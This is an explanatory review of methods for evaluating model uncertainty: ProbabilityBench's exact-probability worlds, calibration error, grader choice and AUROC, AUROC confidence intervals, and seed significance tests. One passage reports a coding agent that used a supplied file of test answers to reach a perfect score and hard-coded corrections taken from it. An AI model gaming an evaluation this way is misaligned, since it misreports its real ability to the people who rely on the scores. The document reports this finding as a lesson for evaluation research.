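*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) contains three artificial worlds that have exact probabilities but are described in ordinary English. In one, a model predicts whether a journal will accept a paper, and in another, whether a company will default on its debts. The third is a security audit of an AI agent that may have passed on confidential information.

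In the peer-review world, a program first draws eight qualities of a paper, such as novelty and technical validity. It adds up a weighted score and a random adjustment that no memo ever reveals, and accepts the paper if the total is high enough and the paper has no serious flaw. A template then turns some of the qualities into a short memo, along with irrelevant details such as the number of figures. Many hidden states of the world fit the same memo, and the exact probability of acceptance is

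P(accept | memo) = P(states that fit the memo and lead to acceptance) / P(states that fit the memo)

The calculation also applies to the text because the template includes all of the chosen facts and no other clue to the outcome. The researchers can raise the aleatoric uncertainty by leaving facts out. With all eight qualities in the memo, even a perfect predictor is wrong about 3.4% of papers. Leaving out novelty raises this error rate to 9.1%, and leaving out technical validity as well raises it to 10.9%.

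Dai and colleagues tested eight decision models and eight ordinary generative models. Each model received 25 memos with known outcomes, then estimated probabilities for 900 new cases in each of three worlds. The main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, which is zero when the estimates are perfect. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in the peer review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two. Decision models mostly gave the best results for their price.

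More examples did not always help. On the peer-review task, going from no examples to 50 lowered the divergence of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model, from 0.199 to 0.411. A predictor that gives every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would have a divergence of about 0.36, calculated from the benchmark's published entropies. With 50 examples, Luna's probabilities were on average worse than this constant guess. Calibration error alone wouldn't show how uninformative the constant guess is, because the guess is perfectly calibrated.

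Researchers can also use ProbabilityBench to test the measures themselves. When Dai and colleagues estimated calibration error within groups of cases from observed outcomes, even the true probabilities had a positive error at every sample size, because outcomes vary by chance. If 50 predictions have a confidence of 0.7 and each is right with a probability of exactly 0.7, the share that is right will typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.05. ECE ignores the direction of these gaps, so they don't cancel across bins. A small difference in ECE between two models therefore means little without an interval or a comparison with simulated outcomes.

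The benchmark doesn't yet test unfamiliar inputs, because the test memos come from the same distribution as the examples. New templates could add a background shift without changing the exact probabilities, for instance by giving the same facts in the style of an email. The fixed templates also leave out much of the variety of natural text. Dai and colleagues suggest having language models write the memos, but any fact a model added or dropped could change the right probability.

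### When accuracy changes too

Even a well-designed experiment can mislead if its measure is affected by something other than the suspected cause. For example, expected calibration error (ECE) often falls simply because accuracy rises.

Experiments can separate the effects of accuracy and confidence by comparing models only on questions to which they give the same answer. Their accuracy is then identical, so any difference in calibration must come from their confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has an average confidence of 0.85 and is right 60% of the time, while model B has an average confidence of 0.90 and is right 80% of the time. A is overconfident by 0.25 and B by 0.10. On the questions they answer alike, both are right 85% of the time, with average confidences of 0.90 for A and 0.93 for B. B is more overconfident on these questions, by 0.08 compared with 0.05, so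 its better overall result comes from its accuracy. The full results are still needed because questions on which two models agree tend to be easy.

### The rule that decides what counts as correct

For generated text, the measured quality of an uncertainty score depends on who or what marks the answers. Liang and colleagues observe that papers often don't state their marking rule, even though researchers compare results obtained under different rules.

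*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much the marking rule matters. It marked the same answers using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and using GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table shows AUROC for detecting Mistral 7B's wrong answers to Natural Questions. EigenScore measures how much the internal vectors of sampled answers vary, and effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of vectors covers.

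| Uncertainty score | Marked by ROUGE-L | Marked by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy ranked fourth of these five scores under ROUGE-L and first under the judge. Perplexity's result fell 31% from its starting value of 0.852. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower value. The effect also depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, perplexity's result hardly changed (0.709 and 0.700).

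Answer length explains part of the pattern. EigenScore and effective rank were strongly correlated with length for Mistral (0.89 and 0.80), and ROUGE-L penalizes long answers. Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, raised AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. But length doesn't explain everything. Perplexity was lower for Mistral's longer answers, so a bias against long answers should have made perplexity look worse under ROUGE-L, not better.

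On 200 answers, the judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence for the judge, but it probably overstates the judge's advantage on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed.

The paper also found that length was a competitive predictor of errors when the judge marked the answers. For Mistral with examples in the prompt, the average length of sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. Santilli and colleagues, by contrast, found that length came last when a language model marked the answers. They had asked for a single brief sentence, so length may have varied too little to predict errors well. An experiment on uncertainty should therefore report how well length alone predicts errors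 in its own setting.

Random marking mistakes are less harmful, and Santilli and colleagues derive their effect. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes don't depend on the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

With a = b = 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1. Comparing causes also requires the judge to make mistakes equally often in every group of models. If it misjudges the longer answers of chat models more often than the short answers of base models, post-training may seem to have an effect it doesn't have. Checking the judge against human labels separately for each group would reveal this.

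### Tuning on the test set

Many detectors have settings, such as which layer supplies the vectors or how many neighbours to use. Choosing these settings on the unfamiliar test set makes the detector look better than it is. If 20 independent scores are all useless, with a true AUROC of 0.5, the best one will still have an AUROC of about 0.56 on average, by chance, on a test set of 109 unfamiliar and 500 familiar sentences. The choice also depends on knowing what kind of unfamiliar text will arrive, which nobody knows before a system is deployed. A fairer method is to choose the settings on one kind of shift and test the detector on another.

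In an extreme case from ProbabilityBench, Dai and colleagues asked a coding agent to write programs that predict outcomes, and gave it a file with the test answers. One of its programs for the default task looked up the answers and got all 500 cases right, although even a perfect predictor would average only 97.5%. Without the file, it got 83.8% right. Another program, written for the audit task, had eleven corrections from the test answers built into its code, so removing the file did not change its accuracy. The perfect scores exposed both programs' use of the test answers only because the highest achievable accuracy was known. On an ordinary benchmark, such a score might have passed for an improvement.

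### How precise is an AUROC?

Ulmer and colleagues' ensemble of LSTMs had an AUROC of 0.60 for separating Danish tweets from news, and there were only 109 tweets. A common approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of A, due to Hanley and McNeil, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (mn)

where m is the number of unfamiliar sentences and n the number of familiar ones. With m = 109 and an assumed n = 500, the standard error is 0.031, so the 95% interval is about ±0.06, from 0.54 to 0.66. The smaller group limits the precision. Raising n from 500 to 5,000 hardly changes the interval, while raising m from 109 to 1,000 halves it to ±0.03.

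The formula assumes that the sentences are independent. Tweets by the same person or about the same event resemble one another, so the true interval is wider than the calculated one. The formula also covers only a single AUROC, not the difference between two. Two scores tested on the same sentences share much of their sampling error, so it is better to compare them by resampling the sentences many times and recalculating the difference in AUROC each time.

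### Testing differences between seeds

Results also vary between training runs, and a single summary statistic can hide how they vary. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *deep-significance*, give an example from thousands of part-of-speech tagging runs trained with either Adam or RMSprop. Adam has the higher average accuracy (92.2% against 91.9%), but RMSprop has the higher median (93.5% against 93.2%).

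Almost Stochastic Order (ASO), a test that Dror and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, compares the whole distributions. One method is fully better than another if its worst run beats the other's worst run, its median beats the other's median, and so on at every rank. Real results seldom meet this standard, so ASO measures how far they depart from it:

ε = (sum of squared differences at ranks where A is worse) / (sum of squared differences at all ranks)

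This form applies when both methods have the same number of runs. Suppose the accuracies of A's five runs are 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78, and those of B's are 69, 70, 71, 72 and 79. Subtracting B's accuracy from A's at each rank gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and −1, so ε = 1/31, or about 0.03. A value of 0 means A is better at every rank, and 1 means B is.

Five runs are a small sample, so ASO adds a margin for error and reports an upper bound, ε_min. With five runs per model and a 5% significance level, the margin is about 1.04σ, where σ comes from resampling the runs. If σ is 0.2, ε_min is about 0.24. Whether A counts as better depends on the threshold. *Kompetencer* (2022), a study of Danish job advertisements that also used five seeds per model, accepts any value below 0.5. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen recommend 0.2, so 0.24 would be slightly too high.

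In their simulations with that threshold, ASO produced no more false positives than standard tests such as the t-test, but it missed more real differences. So if ASO finds no difference between LSTMs and transformers with five seeds each, that doesn't rule out an effect of architecture. An interval for the size of the difference would be more informative.

The 60-model design has 12 combinations of architecture, pre-training and training-set size, which make 66 possible pairs. If all of them are compared, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by 66. That leaves less than 0.08% for each pair and makes real effects very hard to detect with five seeds per combination. Choosing a few comparisons in advance avoids most of this loss of statistical power. ASO also compares only two groups at a time, so it can't test a difference of differences, which involves four groups and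 can be tested by resampling the seeds within each group.

Extra seeds don't make up for a small test set. If all 60 models are tested on the same 109 unfamiliar sentences, an unusual selection of sentences affects all of their results. Those results can agree closely across seeds and still be wrong for other text of the same kind. Resampling the sentences as well as the seeds includes both sources of error in the interval.
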